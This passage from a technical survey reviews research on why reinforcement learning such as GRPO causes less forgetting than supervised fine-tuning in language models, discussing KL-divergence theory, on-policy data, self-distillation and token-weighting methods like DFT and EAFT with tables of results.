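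Their case against activation change as a predictor of forgetting is weaker. In the digit network, SFT and RL runs with equal activation change forgot different amounts, so no single curve fitted both. For language models, they compared which Wikipedia paragraphs lie close together in the activations before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the same neighbours. RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56 at similar new-task accuracy. This measure is more sensitive to structure than the averaged drift that failed in the study by Huan and colleagues, but they don't report a fit between it and forgetting, so it remains only a possible predictor.

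### Why RL might find the nearest solution

*RL's Razor* also proves a theorem about policy gradient, the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO. The theorem treats training as two alternating steps.

First, take the current model $\pi$, sample answers and throw away the wrong ones. What remains is the model's own distribution over the set $S$ of correct answers, scaled up to add to 1. Of all distributions that are always correct, it is the closest to $\pi$, because for any such distribution $q$

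$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi(S).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the term before it is zero only if $q$ is the rescaled distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid S)$.

Second, move the model towards that target by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ over the set $\Pi$ of distributions that the network can represent. With a reward of 1 or 0, a policy-gradient step goes in exactly this direction, since wrong answers contribute nothing to the sum. (Subtracting the average reward leaves the expected direction unchanged.) A known result on alternating projections then gives the endpoint:

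$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always correct. RL ends at the correct policy closest to where it started. SFT goes wherever the teacher's answers lead.

In the earlier example, the base model puts 0.70 on A (its own style), 0.29 on B (wrong) and 0.01 on C (the teacher's style). Suppose training reduces B to 0.01. A model that keeps the old ratio of A to C ends with 0.976 on A and 0.014 on C. One that has taken on the teacher's style might end with 0.01 on A and 0.98 on C. Both are right 99% of the time, but the forward KL from the base model is 0.74 for the first and 3.90 for the second.

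*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits KL into one part that depends only on the success rate and two that depend on how probability moves within the correct answers and within the wrong ones. This split explains these numbers. Going from 71% to 99% correct always adds 0.74. That is the first model's entire KL, while the second has another 3.16 because it replaced one correct answer with another.

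### Two directions of KL

The law uses forward KL, but the theorem is about minimising reverse KL. In the example, a model that never gives the wrong answer, B, can have a reverse KL of only 0.34, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives no probability to an answer that the base model gave 29% of the time. The example therefore leaves 1% on B to keep the forward KL finite. Leaving 0.1% instead would raise the forward KL from 0.74 to 1.40, although a user would hardly notice the difference.

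The mismatch matters less if the models have equal success rates. By the same split, both directions are then smallest for the model that scales up the base model's probabilities for all correct answers by one factor and scales down those for all wrong answers by another. Which of two other models is closer to the base model can still depend on the direction. Suppose two models are both 99% correct, but the first answers C 9% of the time and the second only once in ten billion answers. The second is closer in reverse KL (0.31 against 0.39), while the first is closer in forward KL (0.78 against 0.92). In practice the choice may matter little, since reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL in the digit experiment.

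### Gaps between the theorem and real training

The theorem assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that the set of possible answers is finite, and that the model can represent an always-correct policy. It also assumes that $\Pi$ is an exponential family (roughly, the distributions a softmax produces when its logits depend linearly on the parameters) in which every answer has nonzero probability. An always-correct policy would give wrong answers zero probability, which contradicts this last requirement, so the result makes sense only as a statement about a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not in general form such a family, and offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

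It also assumes that the model completes each projection, or nearly does. A real update is one small step, which changes the endpoint. In the example, RL raises the logit of A far more than that of C, so the ratio of their probabilities changes. If the logits can move independently and training follows the exact gradient until B is down to 1%, C shrinks to about 0.2% instead of growing to 1.4%. The forward KL is 0.75 instead of 0.74, so the model stays close to the base model but has nearly lost a correct answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same collapse in GRPO, where the reward does not constrain how probability is divided among correct answers.

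The reward itself does not favor solutions close to the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that infinitely many distributions earn the maximum binary reward. A KL penalty with a weight approaching zero would select the base model restricted to correct answers. Without a penalty, any preference for solutions close to the base model has to come from the path that training takes.

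Small updates based on a model's own answers don't always preserve what the model already did well. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Gradient ascent on the exact expected reward drives that answer's probability almost to zero before it recovers, while the average reward rises the whole time. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. The example uses graded rewards, so it falls outside the theorem.

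Sampling from the model also does not guarantee a target close to the base model. In self-distillation, a model writes answers and then learns, token by token, from a copy of itself that has seen extra information such as the solution. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Denser ≠ Better* that the copy's targets generally lie further from the base model, in reverse KL, than the closest policy with the same success rate. In their experiments, self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO. This is consistent with the law, which they assume in their theory but do not test.

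### Tests by other groups

Chen and colleagues tested the law on 18 language models, covering two base models, three new tasks and three training methods. "Self-SFT" trains on the base model's own correct answers, and "SFT" trains on those of a much larger Llama model. The training tasks are IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Each cell gives the forward KL, then the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points.

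| Base model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

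The correlation between KL and forgetting across all 18 points is 0.52, so a straight line would explain only 27% of the variation. The fit is weak partly because the Countdown KL values are very large, probably from being summed over long answers. Taking the logarithm of KL raises the correlation to 0.62, which is still modest.

The rows are more revealing than the overall figure. GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the model with the larger KL forgot more in only two rows out of six. So KL reliably told RL from SFT here but did no better than chance at ranking SFT models. Any property that differs between RL and SFT would produce a correlation in such data. (GRPO also had a KL penalty in these runs, though removing it made little difference in most cases.)

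Distance predicts forgetting less well in comparisons between rows. Llama moved 70.6 from the base model in GRPO training on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen moved 3.0 in Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. If a law relates distance to forgetting in language models, its curve must be different for each task.

Self-SFT also complicates the oracle result. The base model's own correct answers are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to the base model, the kind of target that led to the least forgetting in the digit network. Yet Llama lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU. One likely reason is that it trained on at most five fixed answers per prompt, with two passes over them. This can make those particular answers more likely without teaching the model the distribution they came from. The resulting KL of 39.3 suggests that the model ended up far from its target.

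In a second test, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) taught models new facts from news-style and biomedical documents. It correlated KL on the training material with the drop on IFEval and on mathematics, for two models and two sets of documents. The eight correlations range from −0.55 to +0.54, and three are negative. Each is based on only six fine-tuned models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance. These results therefore neither support nor refute the law, and they don't include RL.

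The same study added a KL penalty to SFT. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on the news documents, the penalty almost eliminated the loss in mathematics, but the model also learned less of the news. Its mathematics score was 37.2 before training, 23.9 after plain SFT and 36.2 after SFT with the penalty. The penalty barely helped the 7B model, whose corresponding scores were 49.9, 24.5 and 27.6. To test whether distance from the base model alone explains these results, one would need to know how far each penalised model moved.

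Other results from 2026 are harder to use as evidence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports an RL model with a larger KL than its SFT counterpart and less forgetting, but it measures KL on the old tasks. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for learning many tasks in sequence, shows a rank correlation of −0.65 between new-task KL and forgetting across 11 tasks. But it measures KL before merging each update into the model, and it keeps less of an update that has drifted far. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds that RL on a model's own actions prevents forgetting only when combined with a large pre-trained model and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

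### What the distance leaves unexplained

Even a perfect correlation would not explain why a change on one task damages another. The definition of KL does not require such damage, since a model could answer mathematics problems in an entirely new way and every other prompt exactly as before, which would give a large KL and no forgetting. The digit network could have done this easily, because one of its inputs indicated whether the picture was a digit or a piece of clothing. It forgot anyway, so the damage must depend on how the two tasks share weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that single updates with a larger change in KL on digits pointed more in the direction that makes the network worse at clothing. They say they have no mechanism to explain this, but mention interference between representations and limited capacity as possibilities.

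KL is also a single number for the whole model, so it cannot show which abilities will suffer. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a model's gain on a benchmark during post-training (the instruction and reasoning training that follows pre-training) was a fairly good predictor of its drop on that benchmark after SFT on new documents. Across seven benchmarks, the correlations between gain and drop were 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 for their four models. Instruction following, mathematics and programming had gained most and generally lost most, while general knowledge changed much less. Two models at the same distance from their base models could therefore forget very different things, depending on which abilities their earlier post-training had improved.

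## Whether the model's own answers make the difference

GRPO differs from SFT on teacher traces in several ways. The model trains on answers it wrote itself, training makes wrong answers less likely, and the objective often includes a penalty for diverging from the base model. Any of these might keep a model close to its starting point. To find out which ones protect general abilities, researchers have removed parts of RL or added one of them to SFT.

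Chen and colleagues made a broad comparison of this kind. Besides the small models in the previous section's table, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion on the same three tasks (IFEval, MMLU and Countdown). Again, GRPO caused much less forgetting than SFT on a larger model's answers. SFT also damaged conversational ability. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, Llama 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training. After training on Countdown, it won 42.0% with GRPO and 0.0% with SFT.

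### What the two objectives minimise

A standard argument predicts the opposite result. Let $\pi^*$ be the distribution of answers that training aims at. For SFT on answers drawn from $\pi^*$, the loss on a prompt is

$$-\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi^*).$$

The entropy $H(\pi^*)$ doesn't depend on the weights, so SFT minimises the forward KL. For RL with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the objective becomes

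$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

RL therefore minimises the reverse KL. (The forward and reverse KL of the previous section measured distance from the base model. Here they measure distance from the target.)

Suppose a target distribution has two separate peaks, each with half the probability, and a model matches one perfectly but misses the other. Its reverse KL is 0.69, while its forward KL is infinite. Minimising forward KL therefore pushes a model to cover every peak, while minimising reverse KL lets it settle on one. By this reasoning, RL, which corresponds to minimising reverse KL, should be the method that abandons old behaviour.

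One weakness of this argument is that $\pi^*$ stands for the teacher's answers in SFT but for a reweighted base model in RL. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Chen and colleagues used, the reweighting favours correct answers over wrong ones by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. RL's target is then nearly the base model with its wrong answers removed, so RL differs from SFT in having a target close to the base model as well as in the direction of KL.

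### A simulation with one peak and with two

Chen and colleagues explain the surprise with a simulation on a number line. In the target distribution, an old peak at −3.0 represents prior knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, while a new peak at 3.5 represents the new task and holds the other 25%. They score a model's overlap with each peak from 0 to 1 and stop training when its overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9.

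Chen and colleagues began with a model that is a single bell curve near the old peak, which has to stretch or move to reach the new peak. Forward KL then loses less of the overlap with the old peak (0.64) than reverse KL does (0.70), as the usual intuition predicts. Their second model has two bell curves, one near the old peak and another at 0.5. Reverse KL moves the curve at 0.5 to the new peak and leaves the other nearly intact. Forward KL also shifts probability from the old curve to the one at the new peak, and loses 0.12 of the old overlap. Chen and colleagues consider the second case more realistic because a language model can already do many things.

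The simulation shows that RL can keep old behaviour, but several of its settings favour RL. Forward KL used a learning rate of 0.15, against 0.01 for reverse KL, because forward KL failed to reach the new peak at 0.01. RL also began to forget when the researchers moved the new peak further from the curve that had to reach it. RL's target included the old peak, whereas SFT's samples came only from the new one. If the target had left out the old peak, reverse KL would have heavily penalised any probability the model kept there, and the peak could not have survived.

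A number line also has no prompts, so old and new behaviour compete for the same total probability. In a language model, they mostly belong to different prompts and affect each other only through shared weights.

### GRPO with parts removed

The experiments on real models are better evidence. Chen and colleagues first removed the KL penalty, which barely changed learning or forgetting except in Llama models trained on IFEval. This also suggests that the derivation above is not a full explanation, because its formula for RL doesn't apply when $\beta$ is zero.

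They then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each gradient by the raw reward. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, REINFORCE trains only on the model's correct answers. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on the others, in percentage points.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2; 27.8 | 11.1; 38.5 | 25.5; 36.4 |
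| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8; 7.7 | 8.6; −0.1 | 7.5; −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4; 3.4 | 14.6; −0.2 | 60.4; −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2; 5.6 | 9.4; 14.6 | 10.4; 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7; 2.9 | 6.4; −0.6 | 11.9; −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0; 0.2 | 8.4; 0.2 | 29.2; −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO, which could explain why it forgot little. But smaller gains can't explain the result for Qwen on Countdown, where SFT and REINFORCE gained about the same, yet SFT lost 29.2 points on other tasks and REINFORCE lost none. On IFEval, REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot more, so GRPO's advantage term may still give some protection against forgetting.

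Shenfeld and colleagues separated the same ingredients in *RL's Razor* by comparing four objectives on chemistry questions.

| Who writes the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Another source | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct answer over a wrong one, and in this experiment another model wrote the wrong answers. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was much the same for SimPO as for SFT, and much the same for 1–0 Reinforce as for GRPO. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also stayed closer to the base model at equal accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters and that negative examples do not.

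One half of that conclusion is better supported than the other. 1–0 Reinforce was always likely to resemble GRPO, because subtracting the average reward doesn't change the expected direction of an update. The wrong answers used to train with SimPO came from outside the model, so the comparison didn't test the effect of penalising a model's own mistakes with offline data. It also covers only one task.

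### Fresh answers and stale ones

Training on a model's own answers isn't enough to protect it, since SFT on them often still causes forgetting. In the previous section's table, Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers from the initial model, caused heavy forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short of the same accuracy even after ten epochs (passes over the data) instead of two.

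Chen and colleagues also tried Iterative-SFT, in which the current model writes new answers at the start of every epoch. For two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on teacher answers, with little or no forgetting. Answers that are up to an epoch out of date can therefore be enough to learn the task without much forgetting.

Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT are essentially the same in the first epoch. After that, Self-SFT trains on the same answers again, while Iterative-SFT trains on new ones. The harm from Self-SFT could come from this repetition, as suggested in the previous section, or from answers that no longer match what the model would write. Drawing new answers from the initial model every epoch would separate these two possible causes.

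### Reward variance as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute RL's milder forgetting to the way it weights its updates. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text, on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. Accuracy ended an average of 10.4 points below each task's best level under SFT and 2.3 points below it under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 under SFT and rose to 48.3 under GRPO. SFT on all seven tasks together also lowered the score, to 33.2, so training in sequence was not the only cause.

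To explain this, they measure the risk that an update $g$ poses to earlier tasks by $\mathcal{R}(g) = g^\top F g$, where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the outputs on those tasks are to each direction in the weights. Under some technical assumptions, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\big] = \operatorname{Var}[r]\cdot\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathcal{E},$$

with an error term $\mathcal{E}$ that is small when the model is fairly accurate. The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so an RL update should carry at most about a quarter of the risk.

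This explanation doesn't fit GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so gives its advantages a variance of 1 whatever the variance of the reward. That cancels the supposed protection. RLOO, an RL algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing, should keep the protection, yet models trained with it forgot almost exactly as much as those trained with GRPO (2.1 points). REINFORCE, which has no baseline, should cause more forgetting. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the factor would be 0.90 without a baseline and 0.09 with one, but Chen and colleagues saw no extra forgetting from REINFORCE on MMLU or Countdown.

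The size of the updates may still matter. SFT's learning rate in this study was ten times RL's, and SFT learned some tasks better, scoring 62.2 on questions about pathology images against 41.3 for GRPO. Lai and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning or the KL penalty explains why RL preserves general abilities. Removing either one barely changed the average over the seven tasks, but without the penalty, training became unstable and needed restarts. Removing the penalty also lowered the score on POPE, which tests whether a model describes objects that aren't in the picture, from 86.6 to 74.2 when the model reasoned before answering.

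### SFT on an RL model's solutions

Another way to isolate the effect of the data is to keep SFT's objective and change who wrote the solutions. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with a task new to the models, putting nine shuffled pieces of a photograph back in order. The base models solved none of the puzzles, but a 7-billion-parameter model solved 75% after 27,360 steps of GRPO. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on answers alone, on reasoning written by GPT-4o, or on correct solutions from the GRPO model.

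All of these models learned the puzzles about as well as the GRPO model, but they differed greatly on RefCOCO, a test of locating a described object in a picture. The base model scored 90.0 and the GRPO model 89.4. The model scored 32.9 after SFT on bare answers, 52.5 after SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning and 81.4 after SFT on the GRPO model's solutions. Some of this loss again comes from format, because the model trained on bare answers often gave a plain list of numbers instead of the labelled coordinates that RefCOCO requires.

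A text-only version with mathematics problems is closer to the other experiments on SFT and RL. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | New mathematics test | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 49.3 | 90.2 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| SFT, bare answers | 30.3 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | 45.0 | 85.8 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| SFT, GRPO model's solutions | 53.4 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

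A model trained with SFT on the GRPO model's solutions learned more than the GRPO model did and forgot almost nothing, without a penalty, negative examples or fresh sampling. These solutions are strictly off-policy, because a model with different weights generated them before training began. But like on-policy data, they are fairly probable under the base model.

The model that writes the solutions doesn't need to be highly accurate either. Zhang and colleagues stopped GRPO after one epoch, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. They then collected its reasoning and attached the correct answers. SFT on this data taught the puzzles and preserved earlier abilities about as well as SFT on the fully trained model's solutions.

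Their explanation starts from a symmetry. For a small learning rate $\eta$, a training step on example $u$ changes the log-probability of example $v$ by about

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u),$$

which stays the same if $u$ and $v$ swap places. Zhang and colleagues reason that if earlier training on old knowledge made a new solution probable, training on that solution should in turn support the old knowledge. The symmetry is sound, but the inference is looser. A solution can be probable because of training that had nothing to do with the abilities under test, and the product above could then still be negative.

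### One student with different teachers

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. This separates the effect of training on one's own answers from the effect of earning a reward for them. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen base models on mathematics with either SFT or GRPO, then used each trained model as the teacher for a new copy of the same base model. The students differed only in their teacher. Each table cell gives the change in mathematics, then the average change on seven other benchmarks, in points.

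| Base model | SFT | GRPO | Student of the SFT model | Student of the GRPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.42; −0.95 | +5.15; +1.03 | −3.68; −0.21 | +6.08; +1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.79; −4.50 | +6.48; +0.23 | +2.21; −2.72 | +6.17; −0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | +14.93; −2.88 | +10.03; +0.66 | +8.88; −2.15 | +10.84; +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.00; −2.83 | +14.07; +0.75 | +13.02; −4.14 | +14.16; +0.75 |

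With the three larger models, students of the SFT teacher forgot but students of the GRPO teacher did not, although both groups trained on their own answers. The Qwen3-8B student of the SFT teacher lost more than the teacher had. Training on its own answers is therefore not enough to protect a model from forgetting. The students of the GRPO teachers received no reward, so a student can avoid forgetting without one if its teacher provides suitable targets.

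Training with a more capable teacher can still make a model worse. Qwen3-8B-Base outscores Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and the other benchmarks, but using it as the teacher lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 1.91 and 2.70 points. By a symmetric measure related to KL divergence, the student's predictions moved less than a sixth as far as under GRPO on mathematics, but about three times as far on other tasks. This conflicts with the idea that forgetting depends only on how far predictions move on the new task.

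Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of differences between a large teacher and a small student. They divided the teacher's probabilities after its mathematics training by its probabilities before, and multiplied the student's base probabilities by that ratio. The new target differed from the student's base model only by what the teacher had learned in that training. For a Qwen3-4B student of an SFT-trained Qwen3-8B, this reduced the drop in scores on other tasks from 1.92 points to 0.88. With a GRPO-trained teacher, the drop was about 0.2 points with either target. So part of the damage from the SFT-trained teacher came from imitating a different model, and part from what SFT had taught the teacher.

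### Models that teach themselves

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used self-distillation to learn from demonstrations. They put a worked example $c$ in the prompt of the copy that acts as teacher, and trained the student, which sees only the question $x$, to reduce

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

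on answers that the student writes. The method needs demonstrations, as SFT does, but no separate reward. On a tool-use task, the example raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 42% to 100% without any training. This teacher lay at a KL of 0.68 from the base model, while a model after SFT on the same demonstrations lay at 1.26. When one model learned three tasks in turn, self-distillation kept its earlier skills, and SFT lost each one as the next began.

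Although the formula uses reverse KL, forward KL at each token worked best in practice. A student can therefore train on contexts it generated itself while still using forward KL, the supposedly harmful direction. This makes the direction of the KL a less convincing explanation for RL's advantage.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests more directly whether it matters who writes the answers. Its method, SDPO, gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt. On programming problems, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. SFT on answers written by the initial self-teacher learned less and forgot more. The targets in SDPO and SFT came from a similar source, so training on the student's own answers did help.

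That help had limits in longer training. Wang and colleagues used SDPO and GRPO to train models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. With a frozen teacher, SDPO scored 56.4% in mathematics after the first stage, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, SDPO had dropped to 34.4% in mathematics and to 9.9% in tool use, compared with the base model's 48.9% in tool use. GRPO finished above the base model in every category. When Wang and colleagues trained on programming alone, SDPO learned far more than GRPO and did as well or better on most other tests, which agrees with the earlier SDPO result. SDPO's severe losses appeared when they trained on several tasks in sequence.

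Updating the teacher during training can make the results worse. In one version, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, so errors could pass from student to teacher and back. That model collapsed after the third task. In training on mathematics alone, Wang and colleagues instead updated the teacher only once every ten steps, by an equivalent amount. Accuracy on AIME rose from 34.4% to 55.0%, and the score on the science test GPQA rose from 55.9% to 59.0%, still below the base model's 62.9%. The student wrote its own answers in both versions, so the difference came from the targets.

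## Improbable teacher tokens and gentler forms of supervised fine-tuning

If the choice of targets affects how much a model forgets, one proposed explanation is that a small share of the tokens does the harm. Most of a worked solution is text that the student would have written anyway. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the probabilities that several models assigned to the tokens of solutions to medical calculation problems, and found that the typical token's probability was already close to 1. The improbable tokens dominate the training because they produce the largest updates.

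RL seldom trains on such tokens, because the model would have to write them first. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the positions where RL had changed a model's predictions most. At these positions, the trained model's top-ranked token had a probability below 0.01 in the base model in only about 5% of cases with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and almost never with SimpleRL, another RL recipe.

### SFT as RL with a reward divided by probability

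Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make the contrast precise by rewriting the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. Take one prompt $x$ with one teacher trace $y^*$. The gradient is a sum over all possible answers in which only $y^*$ counts, and each term can be multiplied and divided by the model's own probability:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

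The last expression has the form of the RL gradient. The model samples an answer and gets a reward of 1 if it reproduces the trace exactly and 0 otherwise, and the update divides that reward by the answer's probability. In the earlier example with three answers, C has a probability of 0.01, so its weight is 100, compared with an advantage of 0.29 under RL. If the teacher had written A, the weight would have been 1.4.

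The weight reflects a real difference between the two methods, since RL barely changes the probability of a rare answer and SFT trains on it at full strength. Wu and colleagues conclude that improbable answers get excessively large gradients, which make training unstable, but this doesn't follow from the identity alone. The model would sample C only once in a hundred attempts, so a weight of 100 just brings its average contribution back to 1, and the gradient on any logit is never larger than 1.

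Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability $p$, which it treats as a constant. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, training then raises the probability itself instead of its logarithm, and the push on the target's logit becomes $p(1-p)$. Tokens of middling probability therefore get the largest pushes: 0.25 for a token at 0.5, compared with 0.0099 for one at 0.01 and 0.0196 for one at 0.98. When the target is C, the pushes on A, B and C become −0.007, −0.003 and +0.010, exactly a hundredth of their SFT values. On any single token, DFT thus takes a smaller step in the same direction, and it differs from a lower learning rate only in how it divides the training among tokens.

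In the main experiment, models were trained on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions from NuminaMath. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92 before training, 18.01 after SFT and 31.58 after DFT. Weighting each solution by the probability of the whole text, as the derivation literally suggests, left the average almost unchanged at 15.75, because the probability of any long text is practically zero.

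Both training and testing were in mathematics, so these scores measure learning and provide little evidence about forgetting. On factual questions typed into a search engine, DFT did worse than SFT even at learning. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. A fact that the model doesn't know also consists of improbable tokens, and DFT mostly skips them.

### Unsure, or sure of something else

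A token can have a low probability because the model spreads probability over many tokens, or because it puts most of the probability on a different token. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a confident conflict and attribute most forgetting to it. In their example, a model that would confidently write "ball" is trained to write "truncated icosahedron" instead.

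Suppose a target token has a probability of 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 either belongs to one other token or is split evenly among nine. SFT pushes the target up by 0.9 in both cases, but it pushes the single alternative down by 0.9 and each of the nine down by only 0.1. DFT gives both cases the same weight, 0.1. Their entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, differs, at 0.33 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by its maximum of about 3.0. The two weights are then 0.11 and 0.77, so the model still learns from tokens where its prediction was uncertain.

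Diao and colleagues tested this on 19,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. Each cell below gives the change in points on mathematics, then the average change on MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC (a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to).

| Model | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.1; −4.6 | −4.8; −3.0 | +1.0; −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +22.7; −3.2 | +11.5; −4.1 | +21.7; −1.1 |
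| GLM4-9B | +5.6; −6.0 | +1.9; −8.4 | +4.9; −3.9 |

The best evidence for EAFT comes from the 32-billion-parameter model, where it kept nearly all of SFT's gain in mathematics with about a third of the forgetting. The 4-billion-parameter model had almost nothing to learn from this data, and most of its drop under SFT came from CLUEWSC. On GLM4, EAFT still caused about two thirds as much forgetting as SFT. On two of the three models, DFT learned less than SFT and forgot more, so giving improbable tokens a small weight does not reliably prevent forgetting.

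The claim that conflicts are the main cause of forgetting rests on a pilot run that ignored all tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. Forgetting almost disappeared in that run. But when Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, the model's mathematics score fell to 65.6, from 68.3 before training. A model that gains nothing from its training data may forget little simply because training barely changes it.

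### Training on predictable text

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) left improbable tokens out of the loss. They excluded tokens with a perplexity (one divided by the token's probability) above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4. These tokens made up 20 to 24% of the text. They trained with LoRA on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, using the dataset's own solutions. On other tasks, Llama 3 8B lost 34.7% of its score after ordinary SFT and 0.2% when the improbable tokens were left out. Gemma 2 2B lost 38.2% after ordinary SFT and gained 0.4% when they were left out.

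Training on the models' own correct answers also protected them: Llama gained 3.1% and Gemma lost 8.1%. Llama's own answers had an average perplexity of 1.16, compared with 4.83 for the dataset's solutions, so a model's own answers might protect it because they contain few tokens it finds improbable. The comparison is uneven, though, because ordinary SFT made the models worse even at the task they trained on. Gemma's MBPP score fell by 21.8% with ordinary SFT and did not change with masking. Masking did allow learning on competition mathematics, where Gemma's score on the training task rose by 7.8% while its other scores fell by 2.9%.

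Improbable tokens do not cause all forgetting. Chen and colleagues saw heavy forgetting after self-SFT, which trains a model on its own answers, even though a model rarely generates tokens to which it assigns low probability.

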